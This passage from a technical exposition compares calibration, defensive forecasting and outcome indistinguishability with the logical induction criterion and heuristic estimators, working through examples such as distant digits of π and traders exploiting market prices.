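The proof uses step 2, which ensures that the algorithm's bets made no money in total. The best single bet beat them by at most the regret, so no test in the class shows an error larger than the regret. If the forecaster solves step 2 only approximately, this bound grows by the sum of the daily inaccuracies. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer used this way of choosing forecasts in 2005 and called it *defensive forecasting*.

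For n tests, a standard algorithm has a regret of about √(T log n). This is lower than T^(2/3) when n is small, but it applies to tests that fix the sign of the bet at each forecast value in advance. Calibration error counts deviations in either direction, so the forecaster must do well against every pattern of buying and selling across the m forecast values. There are 2^m such patterns, each a separate test, so the regret becomes about √(mT). Adding the rounding error of T/m and choosing the best m gives T^(2/3) again.

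Farina and Perdomo also prove a converse, that anyone with an efficient multicalibrated forecaster can use it to solve the problem in step 2 efficiently. So no efficient method can avoid that problem.

### Passing tests without knowing anything

These forecasters don't need to know any meteorology. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that calibration is the wrong way to identify experts, since anyone can achieve it whatever the weather.

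Sandroni showed in 2003 that the difficulty goes far beyond calibration. Suppose a pass-or-fail test of a record of forecasts and outcomes gives a forecaster who announces Nature's true probabilities at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about Nature has a randomized strategy that passes with at least the same chance against every Nature. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to reveal its plan first, the forecaster could copy its probabilities and pass with that chance. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well when Nature's plan stays secret.

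It matters that the theorem places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Garg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Fortnow and Vohra showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are tests that true forecasts pass but that no polynomial-time forecaster can pass against every Nature. For example, suppose the weather spells out, in binary, the product of two large primes and then the smaller prime. Nature can generate this weather easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. The test fails a forecaster who gave the digits of the smaller prime a combined probability below one in a thousand, and passes everyone else. True forecasts fail at most one time in a thousand, because an event with a probability that low rarely happens. A forecaster who passed regularly without knowing the prime in advance could find it by simulating the weather from the forecasts a few thousand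 times, and so could factor large numbers.

This doesn't rescue calibration tests as evidence of knowledge, because efficient forecasters can pass those.

### Tests and distinguishers

Dwork and colleagues contrast such tests with the distinguishers in their own definition. A test has a right answer, because true forecasts must usually pass it in every possible world. Sandroni's forecaster therefore only has to do as well as the hypothetical Nature that passes least often. The predictor in Dwork and colleagues' definition has to match the actual Nature, because no output of a distinguisher counts as right.

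Their example is a distinguisher that estimates the rate of positive outcomes in two sets of people and outputs 0 with probability equal to the difference between the two rates. Suppose half of the borrowers in each of two towns repay, but a predictor assigns a repayment probability of 0.8 in one town and 0.2 in the other. The distinguisher almost never outputs 0 on Nature's outcomes, but outputs 0 about 60 percent of the time on outcomes simulated from the predictions. It would be useless as a test of forecasts, because true forecasts would fail it whenever the towns' repayment rates really differ.

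This is a good reply for a fixed population, because a predictor that passes has matched real features of Nature and will keep matching them for new people from the same population. The reply is weaker for a sequence. Suppose a distinguisher compares each day's weather with a coin toss weighted by that day's forecast. As in the fixed population, its average advantage equals the error on a multicalibration test, and the regret method keeps that error small for every distinguisher in the class. The forecaster starts out ignorant and learns from the record. If the forecasts concern two towns, they will come to match the actual frequency in each. But this shows only that the forecaster has used the patterns that the tests check, and Nature can change those patterns tomorrow.

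A distinguisher that examines whole histories is harder to pass. Suppose it outputs 1 if it rains on the first day, and that one possible Nature always makes it rain that day while another never does. Whatever the forecast, the distinguisher has an advantage of at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. To pass in both, the forecaster would have to know in advance which Nature it faced. Nobody can measure how often Nature produces rain on the first day, because there is only one first day, whereas an auditor of a fixed population can observe thousands of separate cases.

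Foster and Hart propose judging experts by their squared error instead. This error is the sum of a *calibration score* and a *refinement score*. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50 percent has a calibration score of about 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. One who says 75 percent on the wet days and 25 percent on the dry days has a calibration score of 0.0625 and a refinement score of 0.

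Anyone can correct the second forecaster's predictions without expertise in weather, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. From the third day on, the corrected forecasts are all either 100 or 0 percent, and always right. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this correction lowers the squared error by almost the whole calibration score, for any forecasts and any weather. It doesn't help the forecaster who always says 50 percent, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

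## The logical induction criterion

Someone who has a program's full code can be unsure of its output for two reasons. They may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see, or they may know the input but not have had time to compute the output. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty *empirical* and the second *logical*. Bayes' theorem describes how observations should reduce empirical uncertainty, but standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty.

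The bets on a distant digit of π showed that a coherent reasoner must know every logical truth. This also follows directly from the laws of probability, which require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every true statement implies every theorem, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of each theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not anyone has proved it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a weaker version of the probability axioms, which requires probability 1 only for tautologies of propositional logic, such as "A or not-A". Propositional logic covers only how "and", "or" and "not" combine statements, so this version allows any price for the digit of π. But it gives no rule for changing the price when someone proves a relevant theorem. Some philosophers have proposed letting a reasoner ignore an implication until someone proves it, which leaves open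 what the probability should be before then. A reasoner that priced every sentence at 0 and raised the price to 1 when a proof appeared would eventually be right about every theorem, but its prices would be useless before the proofs.

### Markets, proofs and traders

In the framework of Garrabrant and colleagues, the reasoner gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth a dollar if φ is true. An algorithm must be able to compute the prices, but there is no limit on its running time.

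A *deductive process* reveals theorems over time through a sequence of growing finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A *world* labels every sentence true or false. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Plausibility is deliberately easier to check than full logical consistency. A world in which a digit of π is both a 7 and a 3 can still be plausible until the process has proved that the digit cannot be both.

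Each day, a *trader* produces a strategy, which is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must write down the formula for day n in time polynomial in n. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If φ costs 60 cents and "not not φ" costs 70, it buys 0.1 shares of φ and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ". The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader gains one cent.

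The formulas may use only operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum, so the size of a trade varies continuously with the prices. This is necessary because the language can describe the reasoner's own algorithm. Logicians can therefore construct a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price, like the Nature that defeats every deterministic forecaster. As in weather forecasting, continuity prevents this by guaranteeing that there is a price at which the trader can't profit.

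To define exploitation, add up everything the trader has bought and sold by day n, including the cash it has paid and received, and value the total in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, and W(…) is the value of the holdings in world W. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

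Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the theorem enters the deductive process on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible world its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and gains another 50 cents each day after that. Its wealth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

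A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process includes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one pool and sets prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

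The algorithm first lists the traders. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program in a pair for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing. Every polynomial-time trader appears on the list.

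The second step limits losses. For each trader and each budget of b dollars, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down any trade that could take the copy's wealth below −b in some plausible world. Any trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so with a large enough budget its trades are never scaled down.

The third step is to add the traders together. Trader k with budget b joins the pool on day k, and the algorithm multiplies its trades by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the pool can lose at most $2. If trader 3 with a budget of $2 has $3,200 in some plausible world, it contributes 1/32 of that, or $100, so the pool has at least $98. The pool therefore exploits the market if any trader does.

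Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the pool can't profit. A rule for revising any list of prices adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence the pool would buy, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if the pool would buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the rule changes any price for that sentence to 0.6. At 0.6, the rule leaves the price unchanged and the pool doesn't trade.

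With many sentences, the demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others. But the rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only sentences that cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds a good enough approximation to limit the pool's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The pool's total gain then always stays below a dollar, so no trader exploits the market.

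This is the idea of defensive forecasting, with the pool as the bettor. The algorithm uses the deductive process only to enforce the budgets. When the process refutes a sentence, traders who bought it have less money left to influence prices, and traders who sold it have more. Everything else the prices reflect about mathematics comes from the traders. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how such an algorithm revises its probabilities is not very transparent.

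### Why prices settle down

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. To see why, suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could then make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying below 40 cents and selling above 60 cents.

The trader always holds between zero and one share of φ. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and buys more as the price falls, so that it holds a full share whenever the price is below 40. It starts selling when the price passes 55 cents and holds none whenever the price is above 60. These gradual changes make the strategy continuous. Every purchase costs at most 45 cents per share and every sale brings in at least 55, so the trader earns at least 10 cents each time the price rises from below 40 to above 60.

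The profits are in cash, so they count in every world. The trader's wealth never falls below −45 cents, because it never holds more than one share. If it could buy ten shares in one swing, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after, its possible losses would have no bound. With the limit, infinitely many swings would give it unlimited profit at bounded risk. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so its prices can't keep swinging.

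### What else follows

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties in the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For example, they show that the limiting prices are fully coherent. If the theory proves that φ and ψ can't both be true, but the limiting price of "φ or ψ" differs from the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ, a trader can wait for the prices to settle and then make the same riskless profit every day.

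Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve. More usefully, logical inductors learn to assign high probabilities to theorems that follow a pattern before the proofs arrive. If a polynomial-time program can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, tends to 1, however long the theorems take to prove. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each input n, one can prove this by running the program, which might take 2ⁿ days. The price of the claim about input n is still close to a dollar by day n, once n is large enough. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying such claims at a discount, waiting each time for the proof before buying again.

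The same holds for relations between sentences. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n add up to nearly a dollar on day n, even if nobody can yet tell which claim is true. If exactly three of seven claims are always true, the seven prices will add up to about $3. In general, the prices come to approximately satisfy any linear relation between truth values that a polynomial-time program can output, if the coefficients stay bounded.

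When a sequence of sentences has no usable pattern, the prices converge to the frequency of true sentences. For example, let φₙ be the sentence that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the position of the digit grows extremely fast with n. The position has to grow fast because a trader can compute the nth digit in polynomial time. The sentences are *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the fraction of true ones tends to p in every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time rule can select, even when the rule uses the market's prices. For such sentences, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. If the sentences about π are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, which nobody has proved, their price tends to 10 cents.

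Calibration requires further conditions. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether a very late digit of π, different for each group, is even. The sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next group is false, at most 10 percent of the first 11,111 are. The frequency of true sentences never settles, so a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated most of the time.

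Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove two more limited results for sentences that the theory can prove or refute. Take any infinite selection that a polynomial-time rule makes, with the rule again allowed to depend continuously on prices:

- The average gap between price and truth in the selection comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If the average converges, it converges to zero.
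- The average always converges to zero if the selected sentences are far enough apart for a polynomial-time algorithm to work out whether each one was true before the next comes up.

For example, if the reasoner prices infinitely many sentences near 80 cents and the fraction of them that are true converges, the limit is about 80 percent.

A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. Its current price for a sentence approaches its average forecast of that sentence's price on a later day, so a bettor can't make unlimited money from predictable changes like those in the barometer example. The inductor also trusts its later prices. Roughly, its probability for φ, conditional on the price of φ later being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 percent.

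This trust has an exception. Let φ be the sentence "the price of this sentence next week will be below 50 cents". If next week's price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so it would be a mistake to defer to that price. The theorem avoids the problem by using a condition that changes gradually with the later price instead of switching on at a precise value. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents", the price tends to 80 cents and stays so close to it that no polynomial-time trader can reliably profit from guessing which side it is on.

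If the theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader with one dollar could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. The sentence would always be true in some plausible world, so the trader's possible wealth would grow without limit. One such sentence is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic will assign a price approaching 1 to the sentence that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than a million symbols, or a billion, but its price for the sentence that no such proof exists at any length will not approach 1.

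### Slow convergence and long computations

These theorems describe what happens eventually, without giving a day by which it happens. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for some of them, no useful bound can exist. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Then one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

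1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price is 1 − ε or less.

If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Since no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that can describe computations, f cannot exist. This holds for every logical inductor.

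The construction is also too slow to be practical. If the pool trades in 100 sentences and the algorithm tries prices in steps of one cent, there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists of prices to search, and it may have to check each one in 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. The actual running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify that order. They note that admitting only traders that run in, say, n² steps would give faster inductors that recognise fewer patterns.

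No algorithm can satisfy the criterion in polynomial time. If one did, a polynomial-time trader could compute in advance the price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". It could then place a fixed order to buy if that price would be below 50 cents and to sell otherwise. The trader would make at least 50 cents each time, and it would bound its risk by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading again.

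The same sentences show that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* pairs an ordinary inductor with a second one that can't be exploited even by traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices. For the sentence "the first inductor's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents", the first inductor's price tends to 50 cents, while the second's tends to a dollar when the sentence is true and to 0 when it is false. The average is then about 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader can exploit that average by buying when it is above 50 cents and selling when it is below, in amounts proportional to its distance from 50 cents.

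### Incoherence on any given day

The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so it does not constrain the prices on any particular day. If we set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because each trader can make only a finite amount from the mistake.

The constructed inductor's daily prices are incoherent. On each day, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0, so some sentence and its negation are both priced at 0, and anyone who buys both is sure to receive a dollar. A trader can't exploit this forever, because the pool's calculations include the sentences it names as soon as it joins, and their prices adjust. The criterion also allows an early price of 12 cents for "φ and ψ" alongside a price of 1 cent for ψ. The usual formula for conditional probability would then give φ a probability of 1,200 percent given ψ.

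Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm doesn't select which sentences to work on. Someone who needs a good probability for a particular sentence by a deadline can't direct the computation towards it.

### The limiting prices fail the criterion

A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem probability 1, but a reasoner who used these prices every day would not satisfy the criterion. A researcher writing as Diffractor showed this in 2018 in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*.

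The argument uses sentences that work like claims about an infinite string of bits. Level 1 has two sentences, one for each possible first bit. Level 2 has four, one for each possible pair of first bits, and the number doubles at each later level. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, but the theory can't refute any of them. The prices of the 1,024 sentences at level 10 add up to a dollar, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

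Each day, a trader sells the shares it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence. Since the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and its wealth never falls below −$1. When it reaches the cheap sentence at level 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 in the worlds where that sentence is true. At level 20, the shares are worth over $1 million in the worlds where the cheap sentence is true. The trader's plausible wealth has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. If the prices changed from day to day, the trader might not get its dollar back.

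The trader never has to collect these winnings. Following the cheaper branch at every level even gives a single world in which the trader's wealth is unbounded, but the limiting prices give that world probability zero. Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong, because it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as what the limit is, and proposed two ways to weaken it.

One option is to count a trader's profits only if the worlds in which they are unlimited have positive total probability. This seems reasonable, since no program can list the bits of the string that makes this trader rich. If a program could, the limiting prices of the string's initial segments would all stay above some positive number, and the trader would never find them cheap enough to buy.

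The other proposal requires the trader's wealth to grow to infinity in some world and stay high. Diffractor's trader fails this test because even in its best world it is usually down a dollar, with occasional spikes in wealth. But a reply to the post sketches a trader that would pass. It buys "φ₁", then "φ₁ and φ₂", then "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", spending 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth combination and choosing the sentences so that this buys at least one share. If a combination turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells it at the price it paid and tries another. It spends at most a dollar in total, and if all the chosen sentences are true, it ends up with infinitely many shares worth a dollar each. The reply also corrects an error in Diffractor's example for arithmetic, where some of the sentences implied others, so not every string of bits described a possible world.

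Later unpublished work describes a weaker criterion that some unchanging prices do satisfy, but any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process reportedly also meets the original one. If so, the weaker criterion would admit new methods only if they were tailored to a particular deductive process, and such a method could have the right answers built in.

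## Logical induction compared with outcome indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability and the logical induction criterion both require a reasoner's predictions to hold up only against tests that use limited computing power. But outcome indistinguishability measures a test's success as an average over a fixed population, whereas the logical induction criterion measures it by a trader's winnings over an endless series of days. Most of the other differences between them follow from this one.

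| | Outcome indistinguishability | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner predicts | Yes-or-no outcomes of cases, such as loans | The truth of sentences in a formal language |
| Who chooses the questions | Nature, by drawing cases from a population | The traders, who may bet on any sentence |
| Feedback | A sample of cases with their outcomes | Theorems, in any order and after any delay |
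| Opponents | A fixed class of distinguishers, usually circuits up to some size | Every polynomial-time trader whose stakes vary continuously with prices |
| Guarantee | An advantage of at most ε | No unlimited profit at limited risk, with no date by which the errors end |
| Cost | About s/ε² gates against distinguishers of size s that see at most the forecast for the case at hand, and far more if they can query | Computable, but not in polynomial time |
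| Related claims at a finite time | One coherent random model, which may be false | Prices that may be incoherent today and are coherent in the limit |

Outcome indistinguishability weights errors by how common the case is in the population, so a predictor can pass its tests despite being wrong about a rare kind of borrower. In logical induction, traders can seek out a rare kind of sentence and bet on one every day, so a logical inductor must eventually assign good probabilities to sentences of that kind. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a program that has to judge whether another program will cooperate before finding a proof either way.

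Outcome indistinguishability also fixes the size of its distinguishers, whereas logical induction lets traders use more steps each day. If a million gates can't predict who will repay, a lender facing distinguishers of that size can forecast 0.5 forever. A trader can wait until someone has proved a sentence and then buy it if it is still cheap, which is why a logical inductor's price for every theorem tends to a dollar.

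The tolerance ε in outcome indistinguishability is explicit because every correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by a known amount. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, allows any finite number of mistakes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes a related gap in the theory of logical induction, which gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

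The last row of the table has a similar explanation. Sampling outcomes from an outcome-indistinguishable predictor's probabilities defines a single distribution over cases and outcomes, so probabilities calculated from that distribution are coherent from the start, even if the real outcomes are deterministic. A logical inductor's prices don't come from a single distribution and only have to withstand the current pool of traders, which may not yet include the trader who would profit from a particular inconsistency between prices.

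### A distant digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues credit a 1967 paper by Savage with the idea that a reasoner who cannot compute a distant digit of π should assign 10 percent probability to "this digit is a 7". Logical induction and outcome indistinguishability both support this number, for different reasons.

Outcome indistinguishability is defined over a population, so let a case be a position drawn at random between 10⁹⁹ and 10¹⁰⁰, and let the outcome be 1 if the digit there is a 7. Each digit is fixed, so the true probability is 0 or 1 at every position. A forecast of 0.1 everywhere still passes if no circuit of the permitted size can pick out a sizeable group of positions where the share of 7s differs noticeably from a tenth. Nobody has proved that no such circuit exists, but it is plausible. A circuit could have a few million of the digits built in, but these would be a negligible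 share of the positions.

If the distinguishers don't have access to the forecasts, other predictors may pass too, such as one that forecasts 1 at a tenth of the positions, selected by a scrambling function unrelated to π, and 0 everywhere else. Distinguishers with access to the forecasts can reject this predictor, because only a tenth of the positions where it forecasts 1 contain a 7.

With sample access, a predictor that can't compute the digits can use almost no forecast other than 0.1. A circuit slightly larger than the predictor can recognise the positions that receive a given forecast. If circuits of that size can't predict the digits either, about a tenth of the positions in any large group with the same forecast contain a 7, so calibration requires that forecast to be near 0.1.

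The logical inductor needs a sequence of sentences instead of a population. Garrabrant and colleagues use digit positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its fourth value in this sequence has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Suppose the price of the day's sentence is below 9 cents on infinitely many days, and a trader buys a share each time. A suitably gradual version of the rule "buy below 9 cents" selects sentences in polynomial time. If the digits are pseudorandom, a tenth of the selected sentences are true, so shares that cost less than 9 cents pay 10 cents on average. The trader limits its risk by capping the number of unresolved shares it holds, and its profits grow forever. A logical inductor therefore has to bring the price up to 10 cents.

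Outcome indistinguishability supports a forecast of 10 percent because no permitted test can tell the digits from tosses of a biased coin, while logical induction supports it because any other price would eventually lose unlimited money. The predictor's 0.1 is permanent unless someone enlarges the test class, whereas the inductor's price of 10 cents lasts only until the deductive process reaches the digit, when it moves to a dollar or zero.

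Both claims are hard to check. To audit outcome indistinguishability, we would need a sample of digits from positions that nobody can reach. The first trillion digits are available, but they come from a different population, and a guarantee for one population doesn't extend to the other. The inductor's theorem requires no such sample, but it doesn't give the day on which the price gets close to 10 cents.

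Both standards judge a policy for many digits, so neither says much about a single one.

The example also shows a limit to the coherence of the random model. Suppose we treat "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on as ten separate cases, each with a forecast of 0.1. The forecasts add up to 1, but if the model tosses a separate coin for each claim, exactly one of the ten comes out true only 39 percent of the time. A distinguisher that saw all ten outcomes for one position would have an advantage of 0.61. The usual argument for extending the guarantee from one case to several doesn't apply, because it assumes the cases are drawn independently. We can fix the problem by treating the position as the case and the digit as the outcome, so that the model draws one digit from ten. But this requires someone to build the logical relation into the description of the problem, whereas a logical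 inductor learns such relations from its traders' bets.

### Continuous traders and random forecasts

A bettor who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other price can defeat every deterministic forecaster if the outcome is set to contradict the forecast. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by randomising, and a logical inductor avoids it in an equivalent way, by requiring its traders to vary their stakes continuously with the price.

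Let b(v) be the number of tickets the bettor buys at price v. The forecaster chooses between two neighbouring prices, v and v′, and announces v′ with probability λ. The bettor's average purchase is

(1 − λ) · b(v) + λ · b(v′)

The bettor's average purchase changes continuously with λ, however abruptly b jumps between the two prices. If the bettor buys one ticket at 49 cents and sells one at 51, choosing between the prices with a fair coin brings the average purchase to zero. The bettor then makes an average of one cent a day whatever the outcome, compared with at least 50 cents against a fixed price. Randomising makes the price itself less precise, whereas the continuity condition limits how precisely the bettor can observe it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their traders as having only finite-precision access to prices.

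Randomising works only if the outcome can't depend on the toss. A computable reasoner that prices mathematical sentences can't ensure this with a pseudorandom generator, because a sentence can describe the reasoner's program, including the generator, and so its truth can depend on the number the generator will produce. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could feed a truly random bit into the market each day, but they don't develop the idea.

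Outcome indistinguishability needs neither device. A borrower's true probability of repaying is part of the fixed population and doesn't depend on the lender's forecast, so a distinguisher's output can change abruptly as the forecast changes.

### How far one standard implies the other

Neither Garrabrant and colleagues nor Dwork and colleagues prove a theorem that converts one standard into the other, and two examples rule out the simplest conversions.

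Neither logical induction nor outcome indistinguishability implies the other. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to 0. But if that day's prices are used as forecasts for a population of sentences, half of them true, a distinguisher that outputs the truth value has an advantage of 0.5. Conversely, forecasts that permanently price "it is a 7" at 10 cents for every distant digit of π can pass every distinguisher of a fixed size, but a trader who waits for the digits to be computed and then buys the 7s makes 90 cents on each.

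A limited implication does hold. When a polynomial-time algorithm can settle each sentence before the next comes up, a logical inductor's average error tends to zero. In symbols, let Pᵢ be the price of the ith sentence on its day, tᵢ its truth value, 1 or 0, and wᵢ a weight between 0 and 1 that a polynomial-time rule sets and that varies continuously with prices. If the weights have an infinite total,

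Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ → 0

This is a multicalibration test with a smooth weight. A distinguisher's bet, A(x,1) − A(x,0), is the difference of two such weights, one for the tickets it buys and one for those it sells. The distinguisher's advantage, averaged over the first n sentences, therefore tends to zero. If a weight has a finite total, its contribution to the average also tends to zero. On sequences like this, a logical inductor becomes outcome indistinguishable in the long run to every polynomial-time distinguisher whose answers vary continuously with the prices.

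The weights can depend on the price of any sentence up to the current day, which amounts to oracle access. If the predictor is built as a circuit, answering such queries can multiply the circuit's size in every round of correction. The inductor avoids this only because the criterion doesn't limit its running time. The implication also gives no rate of convergence and doesn't cover sentences whose answers arrive late, such as the claims about π.

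### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often want an estimate for a single quantity, and the Alignment Research Center has tried to formalise how they make one. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. It resembles a proof checker, except that it gives an answer even when the arguments don't determine the value.

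The main rule of heuristic arguments is to treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. The known corrections raise this estimate by about 30 percent. The same reasoning gives the same initial estimate for pairs that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, which leaves only the pair 2 and 3.

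This gives a third reason for the 10 percent. An estimator given no argument that favours any digit would assign all ten the same probability, even for one position considered alone. Christiano and colleagues require a kind of coherence rather than calibration. The estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates, and an estimate must be consistent with any proof among the arguments supplied.

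These conditions apply immediately rather than in the limit, but only to relations that somebody has pointed out. They rule out some simple methods, such as estimating a probability by the midpoint of its proven bounds. If A and B are two bits that are hard to compute, this method gives a probability of one half to each of the four combinations of A and B, although exactly one holds. A bookmaker who sells the estimator a $1 ticket on each combination for 50 cents collects $2 and pays out $1. Christiano and colleagues list six desirable properties and know of no estimator that has them all.

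The later work adds a requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, explore two ways to make this precise. One borrows multiaccuracy from the fairness literature. Draw an expression Y at random from some distribution, let f(Y) be the estimate of its value, and let X be another quantity computed from the expression. The estimator is *X-accurate* if

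E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

If X is 1 for members of a group and 0 otherwise, X-accuracy is multiaccuracy on that group with no tolerance. Take Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the estimate is 3b. The error is 2a, which averages zero, so the estimate passes with X = 1. It fails with X = a, because the average of a times the error is 2. Adding 2a to the estimate makes it pass. In general, an estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X can't lower its average squared error.

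The other approach asks the estimator to judge itself. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be part of Π. The condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Suppose the estimator is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. With no information about the digits, it expects each to average 4.5, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Before the estimator sees that proof, its estimate of its next estimate should be 90, just as a coherent forecaster's current price should equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices.

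The two conditions detect different mistakes. X-accuracy compares estimates with true values, so it can expose a pattern that the estimates miss. Self-prediction compares the estimator only with itself, so it can miss an error that affects all the estimates alike, much as a coherent forecaster can assign a 90% probability to heads on a fair coin. Self-prediction is also easy to fake, because a program could recognise questions about its own later estimates and answer them with its current estimate.

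X-accuracy can't be faked like this, but it can be very hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues studied the average product of several correlated normal variables, which is a sum over all the ways of pairing them up. The number of pairings grows from three for four variables to about 655 million for twenty, but a quick estimator can add up a convenient subset. Linear regression is the natural way to combine two estimators that use different subsets into a weighted sum that is accurate with respect to both. It requires counting the pairings that the subsets share, which is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. They conjecture that no other method is efficient either, although approximate accuracy is feasible when the subsets don't overlap too much.

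Sampling doesn't solve the problem in general, because the quantity to be averaged can have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3ⁿ − 1, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20. But a distinguisher's output is always 0 or 1, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate its advantage. This is one reason multiaccuracy is more practical for loans than for mathematical expressions.

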